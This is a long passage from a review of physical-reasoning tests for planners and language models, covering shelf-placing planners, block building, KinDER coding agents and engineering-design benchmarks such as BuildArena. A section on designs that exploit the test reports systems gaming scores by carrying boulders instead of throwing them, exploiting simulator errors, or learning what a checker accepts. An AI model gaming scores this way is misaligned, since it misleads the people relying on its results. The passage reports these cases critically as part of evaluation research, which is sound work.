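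A model may also have learned the published variants, as with Davis's multiple-choice questions. The egg questions have been online since 1997, on a page that also lists three solutions. Nobody seems to have published a current model's results on them or on the piston questions. Davis's argument that there are too many variants to prepare for is also weaker now. It was a good argument when programmers had to write every answer by hand, but language models learn from more descriptions of everyday mishaps than any person could read.

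Researchers can keep some questions secret, as Wiemann and colleagues did by publishing only 11 of their worlds. They can also generate new questions, as Xue and colleagues did for Angry Birds. But this generator only moves objects around and adds distractions, within limits the designers set for each template, so a program can still learn the template.

Combining old variants is an easy way to make new ones for questions in words. Davis's 11 changes to the piston make 55 pairs. A few of these make no sense, since the cylinder can't be full of both a liquid and a solid, and someone would have to check the answers to the rest. The answer to a pair often can't be copied from the answers to its parts. For example, the piston sinks if it has a hole through it, because gas escapes, and stays where it is if the gas is replaced with liquid. With both changes, a heavy piston slowly sinks while the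 liquid comes up through the hole and collects on top of it.

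## Physical reasoning joined to a planner

Someone who can say what happens to a leaking piston may still not know how to put a piston to use. In Davis's fourth task, a system supplies physical reasoning to a planner, a program that searches for plans.

Davis listed four kinds of reasoning in his funding proposal, all useful to a planner. *Projection* means predicting whether an agent can carry out a given plan and what its effect will be. An example is predicting whether a book on a half-empty shelf will stay upright when a robot lets go of it. A planner needs such predictions constantly because it considers many plans it will never carry out. *Comparative projection* means predicting how the outcome changes with the conditions. For example, the denser the liquid in a barometer, the lower the column. A planner could use this to decide which way to adjust a plan that almost works.

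*Planning* is finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Davis used *safety* to mean showing that no sequence of actions can reach a certain state. For example, an object in a closed box can't touch anything outside it, and a person outside a locked door can't go through it.

Davis didn't intend to write complete algorithms for any of these. He expected to implement planning and safety only in the last two years of a seven-year schedule, and he said the schedule was probably too optimistic. Most tests of planners score only whether a system reaches its goal, so they measure planning directly and the other three kinds of reasoning indirectly, if at all.

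### Putting a book on a crowded shelf

*KinDER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that has to put a book on a shelf. Besides picking the book up and putting it down, the robot may have to deal with an obstacle in front of the book, a bad grip or a full shelf. Task and motion planning handles such problems by choosing both the order of the actions and the movements that make each one geometrically possible.

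The planner starts with a list of actions. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can do it, and effects, which are true afterwards. Many planners read these in a standard notation called PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *COAST* (2024) writes out a "place" action in a similar notation, and in words the two main actions for the book look roughly like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
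|---|---|---|
| Pick up the book | The hand is empty; the arm can reach a grasp without hitting anything | The book is in the hand and no longer on the table |
| Place the book on the shelf | The book is in the hand; the arm can reach a position on the shelf without hitting any other object | The hand is empty and the book is at that position |

Suppose the book is 3 cm thick and stands on a table. The shelf has one gap, 4 cm wide, and the robot's hand has two fingers, each 1 cm thick. The planner first ignores these measurements and finds a sequence of actions: go to the table, pick up the book, go to the shelf, place the book.

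It then has to fill in the details. A program called a sampler proposes a grasp, say with one finger on the middle of each cover, and another proposes a position in the gap. Most random positions on a crowded shelf overlap with something, so *Sampling-Based Methods for Factored Task and Motion Planning* (2018) draws some of its positions only from places that are free at the start. Inverse kinematics then finds joint angles that would put the hand in the right place, and a motion planner looks for a path to get it there.

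The collision check fails because the book and fingers together are 5 cm wide. The planner backtracks, returning to an earlier choice to try another option. Other positions in the gap don't help. A person would see this immediately, but a planner that samples at random uses up its tries. It then goes back to the grasp and tries holding the book by the edge nearest the robot. The fingers now stay in front of the row while the rest of the book slides in, and the plan works.

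If the gap were only 2 cm wide, no grasp would work and the planner would need a different sequence, such as removing a neighbouring book first. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a burner where a kettle is standing. The planner has to add an action because of a geometric detail, the kettle's position. Some planners use such failures to revise the plan. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) describes one that records which object was in the way and adds a precondition that the robot must move it.

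Backtracking can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With three samples at each of four steps, a planner may have to test 3^4 = 81 combinations before it gives up on a sequence. Taking out a neighbouring book first makes the sequence about eight steps long, which raises the maximum to 3^8 = 6,561 combinations.

Much of the physical common sense in this example comes from the people who wrote the actions. Pushing the other books might be the easiest way to make room, but the planner can't include it in a plan unless someone has written a "push" action. The survey by Garrett and colleagues assumes that objects are rigid, that their shapes are known and that every action has a certain outcome. A planner built on these assumptions won't predict that the remaining books will fall over when the robot takes one out. It also needs exact measurements, so it can't work from a loose description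 such as "the shelf is nearly full".

### Language models that write the problem description

In the book example, a conventional planner calls a physical model. A language model can instead write the problem description and leave the search to a planner, or write the plan itself without a planner.

Writing the description takes people a lot of work, so it is attractive to have a language model do it. Common sense should also help here, since the model has to include facts nobody has mentioned, such as that two books can't occupy the same space. The danger is that the planner will find a plan that fits an incorrect description but fails in reality. If the description leaves out collisions, for example, the plan may move a book straight through its neighbour.

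Mendez-Mendez tested this arrangement in two simulated settings. In one, a robot must fit three to five boxes onto a small square. In the other, it must put either of two blue boxes on a target area, with a red box blocking the nearer one. The language model received a description of the problem, the shapes of the objects, one worked example from a different setting, and ready-made functions for calculations such as sampling positions. It had to write the actions, the starting facts and the goal. A conventional planner then searched for a plan, which counted as a success only if it was also valid under the correct description.

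The language models did badly in every case. Some descriptions broke the rules of the notation, for example by using a feature that the instructions had ruled out. Others didn't require movements to be free of collisions, and a few had a goal that was already true at the start. Many plans were valid in the world the language model had described but not in the real problem. The only models tested were small, cheap ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini), so stronger models may do much better. Still, leaving out the collision requirement is a more serious failure than a notation error in a test of whether a model understands physical situations.

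The same study also kept the correct description and let the language models do part of the planner's job. They were surprisingly good at choosing positions, even when five boxes had to fit in the square. They could also choose actions for the packing problem, where any logical sequence works if the positions are right. But most models that chose only the actions struggled with the red box, because no precondition specifies that it is in the way. Adding the measurements to the prompt didn't solve this, and it caused models that answered without lengthy reasoning to make more mistakes in the action sequence, such as picking up a box before moving to it. No language-model version did reliably better than the conventional planners, which were much faster.

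A larger benchmark for writing problem descriptions is less useful for measuring common sense. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) covers 13 planning domains, including elevators, woodworking and logistics, with up to 40 objects in a problem, and a planner checks the results. But a program writes each text from the finished problem file, using fixed templates that state every object, starting fact, goal and constraint. A model could get full marks by translating accurately, even if it couldn't infer that solid objects get in each other's way. A better test would leave out facts that any person would assume and check whether the model supplies them.

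### Language models that plan alone

*PhyBlock* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models without giving them a planner. The model sees a picture of a toy-block structure, along with a set of available blocks, and has to list which block to place where and in what order. The 400 tasks come in four levels, with structures of up to four blocks at the lowest level and up to 22 at the highest. The team built 150 scenes by hand and made the rest through changes such as rotation, so the tasks are less varied than 400 separately built scenes would be.

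The scoring allows for the fact that there are many correct orders. For each structure, Ma and colleagues drew a graph showing which blocks have to be in place before others. If an arch rests on two pillars, a model can place either pillar first but must place both before the arch. Precision is the share of the model's steps that are correct, recall is the share of the required steps that it gets right, and the final score combines them:

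F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model therefore gets some credit for a partly correct plan, unlike in the all-or-nothing appliance tests. But a high F1 score doesn't guarantee a finished building. For example, a plan for a 20-block tower that omits only the last block scores about 97%.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best when the models planned everything in advance, with an overall F1 of 47.4%. It scored 76.8% at the easiest level and 41.8% at the hardest. Random placement scored 8.8%. Letting Claude reason at length before answering made no real difference (47.1%). The most common mistake was choosing the wrong orientation for a block, and OpenAI's o1 did much better when the scoring was less strict about orientation. The models also left out supporting blocks or placed them too late, which is a clearer failure of physical reasoning than turning a block the wrong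 way.

In another version, the models chose one step at a time and saw the result of each. All three models with scores for both versions did worse this way, one of them only slightly. GPT-4o placed very few blocks but got most of them right, with a precision of 90.1% and a recall of only 13.0%. Its F1 was 22.8%, compared with 38.8% when it planned everything in advance. The best model in the step-by-step version, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had an F1 of 52.1%, but Ma and colleagues report no score for it when planning in advance.

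Ma and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about the structures, and the answers suggest that building well and understanding support are different skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified which blocks depend on which others 85.3% of the time. It scored only 23.3% when asked what would happen if someone removed a supporting block, slightly below the 27.8% expected from guessing. Predicting this seems to require only one more step than identifying the dependencies, so the questions or the answer format may have confused it. OpenAI's o3 scored 71.3% on these questions, but Ma and colleagues don't report a building score for it.

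Twenty adults with backgrounds related to AI and robotics scored 94.7% on a mixture of building tasks and questions. Ma and colleagues scored the models on the two parts separately, so an exact comparison isn't possible. But the best model scores were 47.4% for building in advance and 70.0% for questions, so any mixture of the two would be far below the human result. All of these models are now several generations old.

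### Thirteen methods on the same tasks

KinDER, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, is the best available comparison of different ways to plan. It has 25 simulated environments, ten in two dimensions and 15 in three, and a program generates new versions of each. Some of them model only positions and collisions, while others include speed, friction and weight. Huang and colleagues chose them to cover five challenges:

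- understanding basic spatial relations, such as putting a fork to the left of a plate;
- moving several objects without grasping them, for instance by pushing or sweeping;
- using tools;
- fitting or moving objects in tight spaces, where every additional object can get in the way of the others;
- controlling moving things, such as tossing an object over a barrier or pouring without a spill.

The benchmark can give a system the exact position and size of every object. This is an advantage over broader robot tests because a low score then can't be explained by poor vision. The system also doesn't need to understand complicated instructions.

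Huang and colleagues tested 13 methods in eight of the environments, making 250 attempts with each method in each environment. One method was a conventional task and motion planner. Four used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write a list of skills for the robot to perform, with or without example solutions and with or without pictures. Another was a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on demonstrations of the tasks. The table shows success rates for four of the methods. It omits the two GPT-5.2 versions with pictures, which had the same averages as those without.

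| Task | Conventional planner | GPT-5.2 with examples | GPT-5.2 without examples | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a goal in 2D, no obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Press a button, with a stick if needed | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Put a block on a target that may be obstructed | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Use a hook to pull out a block surrounded by obstacles | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
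| Move to a goal in 3D, no obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Move a box and two objects onto a table | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Put an object on a shelf with little space | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Put five small objects into a closed drawer | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.57** | **0.43** | **0.34** | **0.32** |

Two of the eight tasks only require moving to a goal with no obstacles, which raises the averages of most of these methods. Without those two tasks, the planner averages 0.43, GPT-5.2 gets 0.24 with examples and 0.12 without, and the vision-language-action model gets 0.25. The planner is still ahead, but the vision-language-action model is now about level with GPT-5.2 given examples.

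The most surprising result is on the hook task, where the vision-language-action model succeeded in 43% of attempts and none of the other 12 methods got above 1%. The model did this even though the task's flat, simple graphics look nothing like the images in its original training data. It probably helped that the model learned movements from demonstrations and didn't have to build a plan from ready-made skills. But it hardly ever put an object on the shelf, which the conventional planner always did, so it would be misleading to call either of them better at physical reasoning in general.

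A method that uses no language model or demonstrations also averaged 0.32. It tries random changes to its movements in an exact copy of the simulator and keeps the best. It succeeded in 41% of attempts at the obstructed target, compared with 8% for the planner, but took more than six minutes per attempt. The remaining six methods, which learned from demonstrations or by trial and error, averaged between 0.02 and 0.26.

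The drawer task shows how much a single success rate can leave out. The robot has to open a drawer, pick up a sweeping tool and sweep objects into the drawer. A method that imitated demonstrations from images did best, succeeding in 14% of attempts. It opened the drawer in 87% of attempts, picked up the tool in 74% and swept in at least some of the objects in 22%, so it was evidently fairly good at the steps before sweeping. The vision-language-action model opened the drawer in only 1% of attempts, so its score of zero is almost no evidence of whether it could sweep.

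### More buttons and small errors

Huang and colleagues also increased the number of objects. In the button task, the planner's success rate was 0.99 with one button, 0.26 with three, 0.02 with five and 0.00 with ten. More buttons require a longer sequence of actions, and the number of combinations to search grows very quickly. A 1% chance of failure per button would not alone explain the drop, since it would still give a success rate of about 90% with ten buttons.

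The planner's settings probably made the drop steeper. It was limited to ten action sequences, three samples per step and 60 seconds. Its average time with ten buttons was about 38 seconds, so at least some attempts ended before the time limit. With more samples or better-chosen ones, it might have done considerably better. The test shows that this planner doesn't handle many objects well under these limits, but not that its model of how sticks and buttons work is wrong.

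Learned methods were less sensitive in a different task. The vision-language-action model had trained with one obstacle in front of the target, and its success rate fell only from 0.50 to 0.40 with three.

The planner also depends heavily on exact information. When Huang and colleagues added small random errors to the positions and other values it received, its success rate with one button fell from 1.00 to 0.22, and larger errors reduced it to 0.06. People can put books on shelves without knowing exact positions, partly because they can correct their movements as they go. Davis's interest in loose descriptions seems well justified here, though he was thinking mostly of reasoning in words.

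### The work that the scores leave out

Success rates don't show how much human work a method needs before it can attempt a task. Huang and colleagues consider this engineering effort as important as success, but they found it hard to measure and didn't score it. People have to write the planner's skills, the conditions for using them and the samplers. For example, someone has to define exactly when one object counts as being "on" another. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, needs much less of this work, but the two reinforcement learning programs had some of the lowest scores.

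GPT-5.2 used the same hand-written skills as the planner, so its scores don't show that a language model can replace the work of writing them. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to GPT-5.2, because it had to write its whole plan in advance, while the planner could test a choice and backtrack. Giving it examples raised its success rate on the shelf task from 0.00 to 0.55. The examples may have taught it something about shelves, or just shown it which numbers the skills take as input.

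A simple way to report engineering effort would be to give each team a new environment and record the hours they spend, the lines of code they write and the demonstrations they collect. The results would depend on who did the work, but even rough figures would be better than none, because a planner that succeeds 57% of the time after a month of preparation isn't obviously better than a model that succeeds 43% of the time after an afternoon.

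### Later models write their own programs

A newer study removes most of this hand-written material. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, tested Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on all 25 KinDER environments and three others. The models worked as coding agents, writing, running and revising programs. Each got a description of the task, access to the simulator and a budget of $20, but no ready-made skills, and had to write one program that would work for any number of objects. Merler and colleagues then froze the program and tested it on 100 new versions of the task, without any help from the model.

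Conventional planners were available for 16 of the 28 environments and averaged a 47% success rate there. The programs by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 56%, those by Opus 5 82%, and those by GPT-6 Astra 95%. Across all 28 environments, Opus 5 averaged 74% and Astra 86%. Astra's programs succeeded in 91% of attempts at the hook task. In environments with varying numbers of objects, they needed about half a second of computing per attempt, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

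These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.2's, because the numbers of objects were different and GPT-5.2 had only one chance to write a plan for each attempt, with no simulator to practise in. The set-up clearly mattered as well as the model. When Opus 5 had to write a program without running anything, its first drafts succeeded about 7% of the time on average. With fixed feedback about errors and failed attempts, it reached 28%. It reached 74% only when it could design its own tests, although it also reasoned at greater length in that version.

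Merler and colleagues describe some of the ways the agents used the simulator. In the shelf task, Opus 5 could see the positions of objects but not the position of the robot's hand. In one run, it had the robot hold a cube, moved the arm and used the cube's position to work out where the hand was. This reduced the typical error in its model of the arm from 38.9 mm to 1.8 mm. In a balancing task, GPT-5.6 Sol switched to placing small blocks closer to the centre of the beam, and its program's success rate rose from 6% to 64%.

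This is good physical reasoning, but it is closer to experimental work than to common sense. People don't rehearse for hours before putting a book on a shelf. We can't tell from the first drafts' low scores whether the models lacked common sense, because few programmers could write a working robot program without running it. A fairer test might be to ask a model for its strategy before it has used the simulator, then check whether the final program needed a different one.

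The programs also avoided some of the skills that the environments were meant to test. The best Astra program for the drawer task solved every version by picking up the objects one at a time, while the only one that used the sweeping tool succeeded in 15% of attempts. In one of the scooping tasks, the agents moved the whole tray at once. A high score in an environment built around sweeping is therefore no evidence that a system can sweep, although ignoring an unnecessary tool is sensible.

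Some environments remained difficult. Astra averaged 65% in the ten three-dimensional ones with realistic movement, including 14% for scooping and pouring and 3% for a simpler sweeping task. In a sorting task, its programs chose bins based on the order in which the cubes were listed, which worked for four cubes but failed every time with 20. Astra's success rate in the sorting task rose from 43% to 95% when the agents could read the simulator's source code, which specifies the goal exactly, so the earlier failures were mostly due to not knowing the goal.

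Merler and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen parts of the benchmark's code in training. They argue that simple recall is unlikely, given the long process of testing and revising and the use of strategies they hadn't seen in earlier work. This seems right, though familiarity may still have helped. The agents also had exact information about every object, and we can't tell from these results how well such methods would work on physical robots.

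### When no plan exists

None of these success rates measures Davis's fourth kind of reasoning, showing that a state can't be reached. KinDER counts an attempt as successful only if the robot reaches the goal, so a system that correctly reported that a task was impossible would get no credit.

Conventional planners are bad at recognizing when a problem has no solution. Davis noted that planners described as "complete" will eventually find a plan if one exists, but that most of them search for longer and longer plans forever if none does. Garrett and colleagues make a similar point about the two most widely used kinds of motion planner, neither of which can identify an impossible problem. Many sampling-based planners have a weaker guarantee that, if a path exists, the chance of missing it approaches zero as the running time grows. But an hour without success still doesn't show whether the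 problem is impossible or just hard. Exact methods can determine this, but they are rarely practical.

People often see that something is impossible without trying anything. The reader of *The Tale of Benjamin Bunny* concludes that the rabbits are stuck under the basket from a single argument about solid objects and closed spaces, without considering each escape route.

Language models sometimes have the opposite problem to planners and give up too soon. In the study by Mendez-Mendez, they often said that a problem had no solution when it did. This was the main cause of failure in most versions where GPT-5 mini answered without lengthy reasoning. Every problem in the study had a solution, so it couldn't test whether models correctly identify impossible problems.

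A few benchmarks do include impossible tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) has 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable. Most of these change one detail of a solvable task, much like Davis's variants. One removes the only truck in a package's destination city, and another requires a tower of blocks that loops back on itself. The idea is good, but a system that never recognizes an impossible task could still get 80%, so solvable and unsolvable tasks need separate scores.

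*BANGLAPLAN* (2026) does score them separately, on 1,000 planning and decision problems written in Bangla. On harder problems, the accuracy of models' plans fell more than their ability to recognize unsolvable problems. The plan accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, for example, fell from 96% to 69%. In *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), by contrast, all the models had difficulty recognizing unsolvable problems. That test used older models, and neither benchmark is about physical situations.

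Nobody seems to have published a benchmark that tests whether planners or language models can recognize that a task is impossible because of the objects' shapes. A small one would be easy to make. For example, a robot could be asked to stand a 3 cm thick book between two fixed dividers that are either 3.2 cm or 2.8 cm apart. The system would get credit only if it gave both a plan for the wider gap and a reason for rejecting the narrower one, so answering "impossible" every time would earn nothing.

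The task would need careful wording. If it only required getting the book onto the shelf, a system could lay the book across the top of the dividers, and an answer key of "impossible" would be wrong.

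## Physical reasoning joined to engineering design tools

Unlike a planner, a designer can change the physical setup, for example by moving the dividers in a shelf. The fifth task on Davis's list is for an AI system to supply physical reasoning to engineering design software. He explained the task only by citing a paper on Modelica, a language for building mathematical models of physical systems such as vehicles and circuits.

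An engineer assembles a Modelica model from ready-made components such as batteries, brakes and flywheels. The software turns the model into equations and solves them numerically to find the value of every quantity at each moment of one particular run. Matthew Klenk and three colleagues at the Palo Alto Research Center wanted to answer broader questions, such as whether a design meets its requirements for all possible inputs. Their summary of the paper Davis cited, in the Modelica Association's *Book of Abstract of the 10th International Modelica Conference* (2014), lists five common modelling habits that hinder such checks, including leaving models incomplete and adding details that only serve the numerical calculation.

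### Reasoning before the dimensions are fixed

A companion paper by the same team, *Qualitative Reasoning with Modelica Models* (Klenk, de Kleer and colleagues, 2014), explains the method. Qualitative reasoning replaces exact numbers with the few ranges that affect what happens. The program records only whether a quantity is below, at or above a landmark, which is a value where the behaviour changes. This is useful early in a project, when an engineer may know that a car needs a brake but hasn't chosen one, so there are no measurements to put into a simulator.

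One of their examples is a car whose driver tries to accelerate from rest with the parking brake on. The landmark is the largest torque, or turning force, that the brake can resist while the wheel is still. The wheel stays still until the torque passes this landmark. It then starts to turn, and the brake resists less than before because sliding friction is weaker than the friction that holds a still object in place. In the team's numerical run, the resistance then drops from 0.25 to 0.125. The qualitative description is the same for a stronger or weaker brake.

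From such a description, the program works out every sequence of states the system could go through. The method is sound if every correct numerical simulation matches one of these sequences. But the program also produces sequences that no real system could follow, because signs alone often don't settle the result of a calculation. The sum of a positive and a negative number, for example, can be positive, negative or zero. So if one force pushes a part up and another pushes it down, the program has to allow for the part rising, falling or staying put.

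Klenk and colleagues removed many of the impossible sequences by adding facts that the equations left implicit. For example, a brake and a flywheel that always have the same position must also have the same speed, and a torque rising toward two thresholds can't reach the higher one first. These additions cut the number of states from 85 to 37 for a brake, from 241 to 28 for a circuit of resistors and capacitors, and from 5,858 to 646 for an oscillating circuit. Human engineers don't need to be told such things, but the program did, much like a machine reading about Benjamin Bunny's basket.

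The team had two uses in mind. If a design fails in simulation, qualitative reasoning can show the engineer which values to change, or that the structure itself is wrong and no change of values will help. If it passes, the same reasoning can show how far the values can change before the design fails. Klenk, de Kleer and colleagues (2012) had already pointed out in *Placing qualitative reasoning in the design process* that designers use qualitative knowledge alongside their numerical analyses. The 2014 case study measured only the number of states, so it doesn't show whether the tool helps engineers design better or faster.

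### A plank across a stream

Recent design benchmarks test language models, usually in a loop. The model receives written requirements and proposes a design. A program then checks the geometry or simulates what the design does, and the model may see the results and revise. The score is the share of requirements the design meets or, more strictly, the share of designs that meet them all.

Suppose the task is to choose a wooden plank as a footbridge. It must reach across a stream 2 m wide, carry a person of 80 kg and weigh no more than 10 kg. The plank is most likely to break when the person stands in the middle. Ignoring the plank's own weight, the greatest stress in the wood is then

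σ = 3FL / (2bh²),

where F is the person's weight (about 800 newtons), L is the width of the stream, b is the plank's width and h is its thickness. Say that the wood can safely take 10 megapascals (MPa, a unit of force per area) and that a cubic metre of it weighs 500 kg.

| Proposed plank, 2 m long | Stress (limit 10 MPa) | Weight (limit 10 kg) | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm wide, 2 cm thick | 30 MPa | 4 kg | 2 of 3 |
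| 40 cm wide, 2 cm thick | 15 MPa | 8 kg | 2 of 3 |
| 20 cm wide, 4 cm thick | 7.5 MPa | 8 kg | 3 of 3 |

Doubling the plank's width halves the stress, which isn't enough, but doubling its thickness cuts the stress to a quarter. Someone who has tried to bend a ruler both flat and on its edge might have skipped the second proposal, the wider plank. Reasoning only about whether each change raises or lowers the stress would show that widening and thickening both help, but not which helps more. A program with no physical knowledge could find the third, thicker plank by trying every size and get the same final score.

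### Circuits, bridges and catapults

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, the benchmark that covers the widest range of engineering. It has 101 tasks in nine fields, from load-bearing structures to computer chips. Each task comes with a program that tests the design, often by simulation, and a rubric that gives up to 100 points. A design passes only if it meets every requirement. Contributors had to supply a working design for each task, so a low score can't be due to impossible tasks.

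Twelve models made three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, at 34.4%, and GPT-4o's was 15.7%. On the 13 structural tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed half of its attempts. On the seven mechanical tasks, the best result was six passes in 21 attempts. No model passed any of the five tasks on analog chips.

The overall pass rate is weak evidence about physical common sense, because 53 of the 101 tasks are about electronics, computing or signal processing. Guo and colleagues labelled three models' mistakes by hand and found that missing domain knowledge and broken constraints made up more than half of them, while wrong calculations made up at most 9%. These failures add little to the evidence, because the missing knowledge can be something that only a chip designer would know.

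*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses more familiar objects. It runs on Besiege, a video game in which players build machines out of blocks, wheels, braces and other parts. Using text commands, a model has to build a vehicle, a bridge or a rocket, each at three levels of difficulty. A geometry program rejects impossible steps, such as putting a block where there already is one, and returns an error message describing the problem. The game then tests the finished machine once. In the bridge task, it puts increasingly heavy loads on the bridge, which has to hold a minimum weight.

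Nine models made 64 attempts at each level. The table shows success rates for the two best models overall and for GPT-4o.

| Task | GPT-5 | Grok-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, easy | 78.1% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Vehicle, medium | 23.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Vehicle, hard | 26.6% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Bridge, easy | 85.9% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Bridge, medium | 59.4% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Bridge, hard | 10.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
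| Rocket, easy | 95.3% | 31.2% | 7.8% |
| Rocket, medium | 10.9% | 31.2% | 3.1% |
| Rocket, hard | 17.2% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The easy rocket task only requires an engine whose thrust is greater than its weight, while the other two require a craft that takes off and reaches a set height. The bridge tasks get harder because the gap gets wider.

Models most often went wrong by placing a part where it overlapped another, or by attaching it to a face that was already in use. These are errors in tracking the parts already placed, rather than in reasoning about how a bridge stays up. Several models built triangular trusses like those in steel bridges, although the instructions contained no examples of finished structures. When Xia and colleagues showed GPT-5 an example of a very strong bridge, its success rate on the easy level fell from 85.9% to 65.6%. They think the models tried to copy the example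 instead of working out a design.

The scores also depend on how researchers organize the work. In the main test, each model played five roles, including planner, reviewer and builder. With this setup, ByteDance's Seed-1.6 succeeded in 45.3% of its attempts at easy bridges, compared with 22.6% when it acted only as the builder.

In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the same game for seven kinds of task, including throwing boulders, jumping and flying. The model designs a machine by writing a short program that attaches parts to specific faces of other parts. An invalid machine scores zero, and a valid one is scored on its performance, such as how far it throws the boulder.

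The models often proposed a sensible design but built it wrongly. For example, they would describe a catapult with a lever and a counterweight, then attach a part to the wrong block or facing the wrong way. They did much better when they could describe how parts attached to each other than when they had to give coordinates for every part. This is consistent with the errors in BuildArena, so a failed catapult is poor evidence that a model doesn't understand catapults.

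All of these results come from old models. Current models would probably do much better, especially if they could use the simulator freely, as the coding agents could in KinDER.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The winning plank in the table is 2 m long, which is exactly the width of the stream. It meets all three requirements but would fall into the water, because its ends have nothing to rest on. The stress formula assumes supports at both ends, and a checker that relies on the formula never tests whether they exist. A carpenter would add some length at each end without being told.

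A full physics simulator would catch this mistake, since the plank would fall in the simulation too. BuildArena's bridges have to stand up in the game before they can carry a load. But a simulator also leaves things out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not account for material properties, manufacturing, tolerances, safety margins or cost. A machine can pass even if no factory could make its parts accurately enough, or if it would collapse under slightly more than the tested load.

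Professional tools also have gaps. According to another abstract in the Modelica Association's conference volume, the version of Modelica current in 2014 couldn't describe a shaft breaking during a run, because the number of quantities the software tracks over time had to stay fixed. A dangerously thin shaft would keep turning in the model, so the engineer would have to check its strength separately. Another team in the volume replaced a motorbike's rigid swingarm (the part that holds the rear wheel) with a flexible one and simulated the bike hitting a series of kerbs. The simulation became unstable, and the team was still investigating why. A benchmark that modelled the swingarm as rigid might have passed the design with no sign of trouble.

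Longer lists of requirements would help, but a model told to rest the plank on both banks gets credit just for following instructions. As with the planning problems that state every fact, a better test would leave this requirement out of the instructions and still check it in the scoring program.

### Designs that exploit the test

A system can also score well in a way the test's designers didn't want. In the boulder-throwing task, the score depends partly on how far the boulder travels, so a machine that carries the boulder across the field or rolls it along the ground would do well on distance. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to get higher scores, they had to penalize both. The fault is in the score, which counts distance even when the boulder isn't thrown. The simulation is correct here, since a cart can carry a boulder a long way.

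Some of BuildArena's bridges are harder to judge. A few models generated bridges with wheels in them, along with an explanation that the wheels' brakes would keep the bridge steady. This works in Besiege, where the wheels brake automatically, and it broke no rule. Xia and colleagues present it as a sign of creativity. The designs do take account of how the parts behave, but an engineer would want to know what happens when a brake fails.

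Designs can exploit real errors in a simulator too. For example, many physics engines push overlapping objects apart, so a machine that starts with two blocks in the same place may get a burst of speed with no physical cause. Both Besiege benchmarks check for overlaps before the simulation starts, which prevents this exploit but not ones that nobody has thought of. The risk grows with the number of attempts, because a system that searches for high scores will keep any design that scores well, including one that relies on an error.

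Qualitative reasoning can help catch some simulation errors. Klenk and colleagues note that numerical methods sometimes give faulty results, and that a simulated run must be faulty if it matches none of the sequences of events that qualitative reasoning identifies as possible. This comparison should expose a simulation in which a machine with no source of power speeds up on level ground. It wouldn't catch an error that only makes a bridge 20% too strong, because the sequence of events stays the same. It would also miss anything left out of the original model, since the list of possible sequences comes from that model.

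### Trial and error

People often design by trial and error, and a system can reasonably do the same, but this makes its score harder to interpret. If a system produces a working design 5% of the time and makes 64 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. A benchmark that counts only the best attempt would score this system almost as highly as one whose every design works.

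Zhang and colleagues report both the average and the best score. When they trained a small open model on rewards from the simulator, the score of the best machine it found improved most reliably, while its average score didn't always rise. Most of the improvement came from adjusting details such as supports and angles, and the model rarely discovered a different kind of mechanism.

Repeated attempts can also make feedback look more useful than it is. Xia and colleagues took 18 of Seed-1.6's failed easy bridges and let the model revise them after seeing the simulation results. Thirteen passed after one revision, and all 18 had passed after four. This isn't strong evidence that the model learns from its failures, because Seed-1.6 succeeds in 45.3% of first attempts. If it had ignored the feedback and started again each time, about 16 of the 18 should have passed within four more tries (1 −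 0.547^4 is about 91%).

The first revision is better evidence, because starting again would have produced only about eight successes instead of 13. The revised bridges were also stronger, holding an average load of 587 in the game's units by the last round, compared with about 436 for bridges that passed on the first attempt. The feedback evidently helped, but less than the perfect final score suggests.

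Feedback on failed designs hardly helped with rockets. Xia and colleagues chose three models that had failed all 64 attempts at the medium rocket task and added an assistant that analysed each failure and suggested improvements. The best result in any later round was two successes out of 64, and that model had none in the next round. The average height was lower in the fifth round than in the first for all three models, so the few successes may have been luck, although Xia and colleagues call the gains modest but meaningful.

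In EngDesign, Guo and colleagues let four models revise their designs on 71 of the tasks, and o3 reached a pass rate of almost 60% after ten rounds. The models were given their scores and the logs of the tests they failed, so they may have improved partly by learning what the checker accepts.

Zhang and colleagues gave non-experts a brief introduction to the game. These people also found the tasks difficult, but they responded to feedback by alternating between quick fixes and larger redesigns, while the models tended to keep adjusting their first idea. Knowing when to give up on a mechanism is a large part of design, and Klenk's team hoped qualitative reasoning could provide advice on this.

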